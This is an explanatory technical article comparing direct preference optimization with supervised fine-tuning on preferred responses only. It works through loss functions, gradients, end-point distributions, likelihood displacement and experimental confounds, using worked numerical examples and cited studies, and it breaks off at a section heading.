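# Preference optimization versus supervised tuning on only the preferred responses

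## Two ways to learn from a preference pair

Preference tuning is one of the last stages of training a language model. Developers first train the model to predict text in a very large corpus, then tune it on examples of good answers, and after that tune it on judgments about which of two answers is better. The judges may be people or other language models. Each judgment yields a preference pair, consisting of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winner" and "loser").

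A developer with such pairs can discard the rejected responses and train the model to imitate the chosen ones, or use a method such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the chosen responses relative to the rejected ones. Imitation is simpler and takes less memory, but researchers have disagreed about what is lost by ignoring the rejected responses. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, noted that some published studies found reinforcement learning important while others found purely supervised methods sufficient.

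### Probabilities over responses

For a given prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses. It produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. Multiplying these step-by-step probabilities gives the probability of a whole response. The product is tiny for anything longer than a few words, so people work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

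$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the response.

In an invented example, a user says that pens come in packs of three, at 2 dollars a pack, and asks what twelve pens cost. The chosen response is "Twelve pens make four packs, so they cost 8 dollars." The rejected response is "Twelve pens at 2 dollars each cost 24 dollars." Before tuning, the model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −12 and the rejected one −10. The margin, chosen minus rejected, is then −2, so the model is about seven times more likely to produce this wrong answer than this right one.

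### Copying the chosen response

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of given responses, token by token. On a preference dataset the usual version keeps only the chosen responses and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

averaged over the data. This is chosen-only SFT, which also goes by the names Preferred-FT, Pref-FT and Binary FeedME. For the pens the loss starts at 12, and it falls as each token of the 8-dollar answer becomes more likely after the tokens before it. The 24-dollar answer never enters the calculation.

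Chosen-only SFT therefore treats the preferred response as worth copying word for word, but the label shows only that a judge preferred it to the other response. A judge who compares two poor responses still has to pick one, and SFT will teach the model to reproduce the less poor response.

### Comparing the two responses

DPO takes the label as a comparison and nothing more. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from an older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers fit a separate reward model $r(x,y)$ to the comparisons and then train the language model to earn high reward, with a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model. The frozen copy is the reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the setting β fixes the size of the penalty:

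$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The KL divergence in the second term measures how far one distribution has moved from another. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales everything so that the probabilities sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. They then put that expression into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons in which the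 probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the two copies of $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancel. What remains is a loss on the language model itself, again averaged over the data:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

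The quantity $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the implicit reward of a response. It is positive when training has made the response more likely than under the reference model, and negative when less likely. The DPO loss falls as the chosen response's implicit reward rises relative to the rejected response's.

At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so both pen answers have an implicit reward of zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The model's preference for the wrong answer doesn't affect this value, because the loss depends only on changes from the reference. Suppose training then raises the chosen answer's log-probability from −12 to −11 and lowers the rejected answer's from −10 to −14. With β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the implicit rewards are +0.1 and −0.4, the gap is 0.5, and the loss is 0.47. Any other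 pair of changes with the same gap would give the same loss, including changes that make the chosen answer less likely (likelihood displacement).

With β = 0.5, the same movement would give a gap of 2.5 and a loss of only 0.08, so moving further would lower the loss very little. A large β therefore keeps the model near the reference. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert warns that with a small β the model can move far from the reference and over-optimize.

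The two losses also differ in where they would end up with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. Chosen-only SFT would reproduce the distribution of chosen responses, $\pi_w$. For DPO, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, showed that if chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the minimizer is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

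When a response appears equally often among winners and losers, SFT trains the model to produce it as often as it appears among the winners. Under DPO, the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers is one, so training does not increase its probability beyond any increase from rescaling.

### The first comparisons, in 2023

Rafailov and colleagues included chosen-only SFT, which they called Preferred-FT, as a baseline in three tasks. The clearest comparison was in summarization. They started with a version of the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J already tuned on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. From this same SFT model, they trained separate models with Preferred-FT, DPO and PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57% at its best. Preferred-FT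 did not improve significantly on the starting model.

The single-turn dialogue experiment used Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations and the smaller Pythia-2.8B. DPO was the only computationally efficient method to beat the dataset's chosen responses. In the third task, GPT-2-large was trained to write positive continuations of film reviews. A classifier supplied the true reward, and DPO scored highest at every distance from the reference model.

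Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, made a similar comparison on general instructions. They tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 demonstrations, sampled pairs of answers from that model on 10,000 further instructions, and collected preferences both from crowdworkers and from a pool of 13 simulated annotators built from OpenAI models. They call their chosen-only SFT method Binary FeedME. The scores are win rates against OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions. In the simulated column, a simulator supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, while in the human column, people supplied both.

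| Method | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting SFT model | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Chosen-only SFT (Binary FeedME) | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| DPO | 46.8% | not tested |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |

Supervised tuning on only the preferred responses did not improve the score in simulation, and with human data it lowered the score by about six points. In Dubois and colleagues' own table, DPO matched PPO in simulation without a separately trained reward model. This is evidence against their suggestion that supervised tuning might fall short because it lacks such a model.

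The pattern has since appeared in much stronger models. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that further SFT on the chosen responses of a preference set for reasoning lowered every evaluation score, while DPO on the full pairs brought strong gains in mathematics and code.

### Why these results do not isolate the rejected response

The rejected responses may not explain the whole gap between Pref-FT and DPO, because the two loss functions differ in other ways too. In their classification of tuning methods, Tajwar and colleagues list both as learning from a fixed dataset without fresh samples. The only difference they list is that DPO has a negative gradient, a part of the update that lowers the probability of a particular response.

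One difference is that DPO measures every change against the reference model, whereas plain SFT has no term that keeps the model near its starting point. If SFT damages a model by moving it too far from there, a penalty on drift might prevent the damage without any rejected responses.

DPO also weights its examples. The update for each pair carries the factor $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$, where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. The factor starts at one half for every pair and shrinks as the implicit reward of $y_w$ rises above that of $y_l$. In the pens example, it would have dropped to 0.38 after the changes above. SFT gives a preferred answer the same weight whether or not the model has already learned it. The weighting matters in practice. When Rafailov and colleagues tried an "unlikelihood" baseline, which raises $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and lowers $\log \pi_\theta(y_l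 \mid x)$ without this factor, it produced meaningless text in summarization and dialogue.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can also differ between methods. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) ran SFT at $6 \times 10^{-6}$ and searched between $3 \times 10^{-7}$ and $1 \times 10^{-6}$ for DPO and its relatives, so their SFT learning rate was six to twenty times as high. Different losses may well need different rates, but a comparison is less reliable when only one method gets a careful search. In the 2023 sentiment task, Rafailov and colleagues tried four values of β for DPO but varied only the random seed for Preferred-FT. The *AlpacaFarm* appendix gives a learning rate, β and batch size for DPO but no settings for Binary FeedME. Tuning can affect results more than the choice of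 method does. When Gorbatovski and colleagues added a β to ASFT, a DPO-like method that had lacked one, tuning it raised the method's win rate in summarization by 43.4 points. With starting point, β and search effort matched, many of the reported advantages of one DPO-like method over another disappeared.

The starting checkpoint can differ too. For the dialogue task Rafailov and colleagues had no ready-made SFT model, so they trained one on the chosen responses and ran DPO from there. That comparison sets chosen-only SFT against chosen-only SFT plus a further stage of training. (The summarization and *AlpacaFarm* results escape this objection, since within each experiment the methods share a start.)

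Length is a subtler problem because the judges themselves tend to favor longer answers. In *AlpacaFarm*, human annotators preferred the longer of two outputs 62% of the time, and simulated annotators 64%. Picking the best of 16 samples with a reward model raised the average answer length from 278 to 570 characters. A method can gain several points with such judges by teaching the model to write more.

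An experiment that is to credit a difference to the rejected responses has to hold the following fixed, or vary them one at a time:

- the starting checkpoint, including any earlier training on the same chosen responses
- the prompts and the chosen responses, word for word
- the anchor, either by adding a KL penalty to SFT or by removing the reference model from DPO
- the weighting of examples, for instance by giving SFT the weights that DPO would use
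- the number of passes over the data and the effort spent on tuning each method
- the rule for picking settings and checkpoints, which should not touch the test scores
- response length and sampling temperature at test time.

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) sets a good example by choosing its DPO settings and checkpoints based on win rates on held-out prompts, without using the final benchmark's scores.

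Few experiments meet the whole list. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) comes closer than most, though on an unusual task. The experimenters added a vector representing a concept such as "bread" to a model's internal activations and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. The score is the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms. They tuned the SFT checkpoint of OLMo-3.1-32B for one pass on 5,000 preference pairs under several conditions. Standard DPO scored +14.4 points, while SFT on the chosen responses scored −13.5. The anchor to the reference model does not explain this gap, at least for this ability, because DPO without the reference model still scored +12.8 and SFT with a KL penalty scored −15.6.

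### The evaluations that recur

AlpacaEval 2 gives a model 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers against its own. The raw win rate is easy to inflate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 22.9% to 64.3% simply by asking it for detail instead of brevity. The paper corrects for this with a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model's identity, the difference in length and the instruction's difficulty. The length-controlled win rate is the regression's prediction with the length difference set to zero. The same prompt change raised that rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

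The other common tests don't need a judge of style. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems much like the one about pens. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) scores them by exact match with the correct answer. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of around 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across 57 school, university and professional subjects, and researchers often use it to check whether tuning has damaged a model's general knowledge. TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people answer incorrectly because of a common misconception.

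## What raising one response and lowering another does to a model's probabilities

Training changes a model in many small steps. Each step computes the gradient of the loss, which measures how fast the loss would rise as each parameter increases, and moves every parameter slightly in the opposite direction. The DPO gradient has one term for each of the two responses, and the term for the chosen response gives an ordinary SFT update.

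### The gradient and its weight

Write $h$ for the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. The DPO loss on one pair is then $-\log \sigma(h)$, and its slope with respect to $h$ is $-\sigma(-h)$. The reference model never changes, so its probabilities contribute nothing to the gradient. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-h)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

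A training step moves in the opposite direction to this expression, so the first term in the brackets raises the probability of the chosen response and the second lowers that of the rejected one. Both terms have the same weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-h)$. Deleting the second term would leave SFT on the chosen response, with each example scaled by this weight. The rejected response would then affect only the size of each step, because $h$ contains its probability.

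The gap $h$ is β times the change in the margin since the start of training, so the weight $\sigma(-h)$ shrinks more slowly as the margin grows when β is smaller. At β = 0.1, training has to raise the margin by about 22 to bring the weight down from 0.5 to 0.1. That multiplies the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one by roughly 3.5 billion. At β = 0.5, the same drop takes a rise of about 4.4, which multiplies the odds by 81.

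The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the intuition that a pair should get a larger update when the model ranks the rejected response above the chosen one. That ranking uses implicit rewards, so a mistake the model already makes before training gets no extra weight at the start.

### Three responses that compete for probability

A model's probabilities for all possible responses to a prompt sum to one, so raising or lowering one must change at least one other. Suppose a model can give only three responses to a prompt. A is the chosen response, with probability 0.2, and B is the rejected one, with probability 0.3. C has the remaining 0.5 and appears in no preference pair. It might be a correct answer in different words, or a new mistake.

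Suppose also that each response has its own adjustable score, and that a softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The only connection between the responses is then that their probabilities must sum to one.

When A, B and C have probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, an SFT step on A changes their scores in proportion to +0.8, −0.3 and −0.5. The value for A is one minus its probability, and the value for each other response is minus its probability. Subtracting the average of these values, weighted by the current probabilities, gives the changes in log-probability. The average is −0.18, so the log-probabilities change in proportion to +0.98, −0.12 and −0.32. The same calculation works for a step that only lowers B, and adding the two results gives the DPO direction.

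| Small step | A, chosen (0.2) | B, rejected (0.3) | C, unlabelled (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on A | +0.98 | −0.12 | −0.32 |
| Lowering B only | +0.12 | −0.78 | +0.42 |
| DPO direction | +1.10 | −0.90 | +0.10 |

SFT lowers both of the other responses here, but about four-fifths of the probability A gains comes from C rather than from B, the rejected response. The negative gradient does lower B, but on its own it is a poor way to raise A. A softmax redistributes freed probability mostly to responses that were already likely, so about nine-tenths of what B loses goes to C. In the combined DPO step, A receives about four-fifths of the probability B loses, and C, which no judge evaluated, receives the remaining fifth.

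If each response has its own independent score, a small DPO update changes the log-probability of an unlabelled response C in proportion to the probability of the rejected response B minus that of the chosen response A. C therefore becomes more likely while B is more likely than A, and less likely once A overtakes B. Under this assumption, A always becomes more likely. When DPO does make chosen responses less likely, it is because different responses share parameters.

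SFT on the preferred response can also raise the probability of the rejected one if the model rarely gives either. Suppose the preferred response A and the rejected response B each have probability 0.05, and a third response C has 0.9. A small step of SFT on A lowers C's score so much that B becomes more likely too, with its log-probability rising by about 0.72 for every 1.72 that A's rises.

Probabilities like 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 are more typical of single tokens than of whole responses, which are far less probable. The 24-dollar answer about the pens had a log-probability of −10, or a probability of about 0.00005, so removing it would free almost no probability for other responses. Both pen answers begin with "Twelve pens", after which the right one continues with "make" and the wrong one with "at". At that position, the probabilities of "make", "at" and every other possible next word sum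 to 1, so raising one means lowering at least one other.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect of one DPO step on a single pair. The chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. Other responses barely changed, except that one similar in meaning to the chosen response became noticeably more likely even though it was not in the data, which could not happen if each response had an independent score.

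Like Pan and colleagues, they also claim to prove that a gradient step leaves the probability of any response outside the data exactly unchanged. The proof lets each response's log-probability vary freely, without requiring the probabilities to sum to one. C's gain of 0.10 is a counterexample. The unlabelled response keeps its score, but its probability also depends on the other scores. The error is tiny for full-length responses, because the labelled responses have so little probability that changing it barely affects the others.

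### Where the two losses lead

Small steps show the direction of training, and the minimum of each loss shows where training would stop under ideal conditions. SFT would stop at $\pi_w$, the distribution of preferred responses, because its average loss equals a constant plus $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_w \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is zero only when the two distributions match.

For DPO, Pan and colleagues' formula puts the end point at $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \cdot (\pi_w/\pi_l)^{1/\beta}$, rescaled to sum to one. They prove it by differentiating the loss with respect to the whole distribution, but there is a shorter way to see it. Take any two responses, $a$ and $b$. If chosen and rejected responses are independent draws, pairs in which $a$ beats $b$ appear at a rate of $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and pairs in which $b$ beats $a$ at a rate of $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. The odds that $a$ wins are therefore

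$$\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)} = \frac{\pi_w(a)/\pi_l(a)}{\pi_w(b)/\pi_l(b)}$$

DPO is a logistic regression on these labels, and a logistic regression fits best when its predicted odds equal the observed odds. The odds that DPO predicts are $e^h$. Setting the two equal and solving for the model's probabilities gives

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_\theta(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)} \times (\text{odds that } a \text{ wins})^{1/\beta}$$

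Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) proved this relation for label odds in general in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*. If the draws are independent, the odds split into a factor for $a$ and a factor for $b$, so one distribution can satisfy the relation for every pair. That distribution is the one in Pan and colleagues' formula. The power $1/\beta$ appears because the loss multiplies log-probability ratios by β. At β = 0.1, those ratios must be ten times as large as at β = 1 to match the same odds.

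The exponent has a large effect. Suppose the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rejected responses come from that same distribution. The frequencies among the chosen responses are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the ratios of $\pi_w$ to $\pi_l$ are 0.8, 1 and 1.5.

| Distribution | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model and rejected responses | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
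| Chosen responses, where SFT ends | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| DPO, β = 2 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| DPO, β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | under 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

At β = 1, DPO reaches exactly the same distribution as SFT, because $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\pi_l$ cancel. With a larger β, the model stops short of the chosen distribution, and with a smaller β it goes past it. At β = 0.1, 1.5 is raised to the tenth power, which is about 58, so the third response gets almost all the probability even though it makes up less than a third of the chosen data.

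Pan and colleagues' formula implies that a DPO model can do far better than the average chosen response. If the third response is the best of the three, the model ends up giving it 97% of the time. The formula gives no reason to expect responses better than any in the data. Pan and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect a DPO model to write much better responses than the chosen ones, but this caution applies only to the best chosen response, not the average one.

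The same exponent also magnifies a judge's biases. If the labels depended only on length, and the longer answer won 62% of the time, as it did with *AlpacaFarm*'s human annotators, the exact DPO solution with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of a longer answer against a shorter one by more than 130. SFT would also make longer answers more common, but only as common as they are among the preferred responses.

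*Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied the case in which the chosen responses come from the reference model. SFT then leaves the model's probabilities unchanged because they already match $\pi_w$, but DPO still changes them if the rejected responses come from a different distribution. Suppose the reference model again gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their probabilities among the rejected responses are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. DPO at β = 1 then ends near 0.37, 0.27 and 0.36. The third response gains probability because it is less common among the rejected responses than among the chosen ones.

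Won and colleagues inverted the formula and found that DPO reaches a given target $\pi^*$ if the rejected responses are sampled in proportion to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \cdot (\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi^*)^{\beta}$, which makes responses the target should avoid more common among them. They tested this on a softmax with independent scores, using sharper and flatter versions of the reference distribution as targets. DPO converged to the target, and the four other preference losses they tested did not get as close. The case has some basis in practice, because developers often run SFT on the chosen responses before DPO, which brings the reference model close to $\pi_w$.

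Tajwar and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the various preference methods all aim at the same optimal model and would reach it given full data coverage and infinite computation. These end points show that this is true of chosen-only SFT and DPO only in special cases, such as when β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model. In other cases, more data and computation would lead the two methods to different models.

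### What the end points assume

The strongest assumption is that the chosen and rejected responses are independent. This is reasonable when the chosen responses come from one source, such as a stronger model, and the rejected ones from another. It is less reasonable in the more traditional setup, where a model writes two answers and a judge picks one, because each answer's label depends on the other answer.

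Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, and a judge who sees both picks the better one 90% of the time. Half of the sampled pairs contain the same answer twice, so the better answer makes up only 70% of winners and 30% of losers. Pan and colleagues' formula would put the odds between the two answers at 5.4 to 1, while DPO would fit the 9 to 1 odds in the pairs it trains on. Raised to the tenth power, these odds become about 23 million to 1 and 3.5 billion to 1. In this case, the formula gets the direction of the change right but understates its size.

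The data must also cover every response. DPO evaluates the model only on responses in the dataset, so its loss fixes only the ratios among those responses' probabilities, as Kim, Bai and colleagues proved. Take A, B and C from the earlier example, with β = 1, and suppose judges prefer A to B three times in four. The loss is at its minimum whenever A is twice as likely as B. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 meet that condition, but so do 0.02, 0.01 and 0.97, which leave the preferred response with a tenth of its original probability. The RLHF objective doesn't leave the probabilities open in this way, because its KL penalty applies to everything the model can produce.

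Which of these minima a model reaches depends on the path training takes. Gradient descent on three independent scores would stop at probabilities of about 0.34, 0.17 and 0.49, leaving C's almost unchanged. But a neural network has no separate score for each response, and the loss allows a much worse solution.

The formula also assumes that training reaches the minimum. Kim, Bae and colleagues note that limited model capacity and imperfect optimization often prevent this. Most real datasets also contain each pair of responses only once, so the observed odds are one to zero, and only an infinite margin would match them. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so a developer has to decide when to stop training. The table above is best read as showing the direction in which a small β pulls, since a real training run ends long before it reaches that limit.

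### Lowering a response without a brake

The loss has no minimum if we drop the comparison and just raise $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and lower $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ at a constant rate. A log-probability has no lower limit, so making the rejected response less likely always improves the loss, however unlikely that response has become.

The downward push on a response gets stronger as the response becomes less likely. In a softmax, the push lowers the score of a response with probability $p$ by an amount proportional to $1-p$, which is 0.7 when $p$ is 0.3 and 0.999 when $p$ is 0.001.

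Rafailov and colleagues blamed this unconstrained minimization for the meaningless text from their "unlikelihood" baseline, which on summarization included long runs of the word "when". The name comes from Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), who used a much gentler loss in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* to stop language models from repeating themselves. When their standard model always picked the most likely next word, 43% of the word sequences they counted were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text.

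For each unwanted token with probability $p$, Welleck and colleagues added a penalty of $-\log(1-p)$ to the usual likelihood loss. This penalty falls to zero as $p$ does, and its gradient with respect to the token's score is $p$, so the downward push on a token with probability 0.3 is 300 times as strong as on one with probability 0.001. Training with this penalty reduced repetition without harming the model's ability to predict text.

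They also worked out that, with equal weight on the two parts of the loss, tokens that are neither the right answer nor the unwanted one get higher scores only when the unwanted token's probability is above one half. In the three-response example, this loss would change A, B and C in proportion to +1.03, −0.45 and −0.14. C falls less than under SFT, whereas under DPO it rises.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found the same problem in unlearning, where the aim is to make a model forget part of its training data. They tested on biographies of 200 fictitious authors. When they simply lowered the probability of the text to be forgotten, forgetting improved briefly, then the model's general abilities collapsed and it produced gibberish.

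Their remedy was to take the DPO loss and leave out the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

This loss can't fall below zero, and the weight on the downward push shrinks as the response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. The loss still has no minimum, because it reaches zero only at a probability of zero, but Zhang and colleagues proved that the model drifts toward collapse exponentially more slowly than under an unweighted push. As β approaches zero, the weight stops shrinking and the method becomes equivalent to the unweighted push.

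The result helps explain why DPO is more stable than Rafailov and colleagues' baseline. That baseline trained on chosen responses and still broke down on the harder tasks, whereas Zhang and colleagues' loss used no chosen responses and was far more stable than lowering probabilities without a shrinking weight. The shrinking weight seems to do more to prevent collapse than training on chosen responses does.

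### Whether the rejected response takes over

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, argue that the rejected response comes to dominate DPO even with this brake. The loss depends on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so driving the rejected probability toward zero can make the loss arbitrarily small, even if the chosen probability also falls. A model that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one a billionth has a lower loss than one that gives them 0.9 and 0.05. They add that the slope of the loss with respect to the rejected probability is proportional to $1/\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

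To see whether this happens in practice, they trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 1% of a common preference dataset, UltraFeedback, for 100 passes. The log-probabilities of both responses fell, with the rejected response's falling faster, so some probability must have moved to responses outside the data. However, few developers would repeat a small dataset 100 times, and the learning rate was 50 times Rafailov and colleagues' default. The run shows where the loss can lead after very long training, but it is weaker evidence about a normal run of a few passes.

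The argument about the ratio holds when a pair has a single, certain label. It shows that the loss permits a bad solution, which is the same gap in coverage that Kim, Bai and colleagues described. If the data contain the same pair with conflicting labels, the best ratio is finite and the probability of the rejected response need not fall to zero.

The argument from $1/\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ is weaker, because training adjusts parameters and only indirectly changes probabilities. In a softmax, a given change in a response's score changes its probability in proportion to that probability, which cancels the growth of $1/\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ as the probability falls. In the three-response example, the DPO direction raises A's score by 1 and lowers B's by 1, however small B's probability has become.

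There is a better case for dominance at the level of individual tokens. Once the two pen answers diverge, their words follow different texts and no longer compete in the same softmax. The push on each word's score is then proportional to one minus its probability. A word in the chosen answer that training has raised to 0.9 gets an upward push of only 0.1, while a word in the rejected answer that has fallen to 0.01 gets a downward push of 0.99. The shared weight shrinks both pushes by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ratio. The better a model has learned the chosen answer, therefore, the more of each further update comes from the rejected one.

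## Why preferred responses can become less likely during DPO

DPO often leaves the chosen responses less likely than they were before training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). By their definition, it occurs when training lowers both the preference loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. They apply the same test to individual pairs.

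Such a fall can happen because the loss depends only on how much the margin has changed. In the pens example, the loss would have been just as low if both answers had become less likely, with the right one falling from −12 to −13 and the wrong one from −10 to −16.

DPO allows the preferred response to become less likely, but something else has to cause it. If responses had independent scores, the preferred response would always become more likely, so the cause has to be the parameters they share. A language model computes the probabilities of all its responses with the same weights, so an update that makes one response less likely can also make another less likely.

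### When lowering one response lowers the other

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. Each is a long list with one number per parameter. A DPO step changes the parameters in proportion to $g_w - g_l$. If the step is small, a response's log-probability changes by the inner product of its gradient with the step (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results). Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, used this approximation to work out what one step does to each response:

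$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx C\,\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

$C$ is the learning rate times the weight $\beta\,\sigma(-h)$ from the DPO gradient. It is always positive, so the chosen response becomes less likely when $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ is greater than $\|g_w\|^2$. The inner product is large when parameter changes that would make one response more likely would also make the other more likely. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling "gradient entanglement".

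Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the margin grows by $C\,\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. A step can raise the chosen response's probability and lower the rejected one's, lower both, or raise both, but it can't lower the chosen response's probability while raising the rejected one's. Both rise when the inner product is greater than $\|g_l\|^2$. A rise in both could matter in safety training, where the developer mainly wants to eliminate the rejected response.

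The chosen response becomes less likely when the cosine between the two gradients is greater than $\|g_w\| / \|g_l\|$. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Since it is never above 1, this can happen only if the rejected response has the longer gradient. If that gradient is twice as long, any cosine above 0.5 is enough. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected response often had the longer gradient. One likely reason is that tokens to which the model already assigns high probability produce small gradients, and chosen responses tend to contain more of these tokens, especially after SFT on those responses.

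Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, put the same relation in continuous time and let the loss give the two responses different weights, $d_w$ and $d_l$:

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) = d_w \|g_w\|^2 - d_l \langle g_w, g_l\rangle$$

They call the first term self-reinforcement and the second coupling drag. The theorem adds little, because Yuan and colleagues had already derived the equivalent formula for small steps. The measurements are more useful. The cosine was typically positive in training runs on models with 410 million to 7 billion parameters, so the drag usually works against the chosen response.

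When the gradients $g_w$ and $g_l$ have a positive cosine $\rho$, the chosen response's probability rises and the rejected one's falls only if $d_w/d_l$ lies between $\rho\,\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$ and $\|g_l\|/(\rho\,\|g_w\|)$. Below that range both probabilities fall, and above it both rise. The range narrows as $\rho$ approaches 1. DPO fixes $d_w/d_l$ at 1, so it cannot adjust the ratio for pairs whose range excludes 1.

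This analysis describes a small step of plain gradient descent on one pair. In practice, developers train on batches of many pairs, with optimizers such as AdamW that rescale the step for each parameter separately. Chen and colleagues therefore use their equations to predict the direction of change, not the exact path.

### A model with one trainable number

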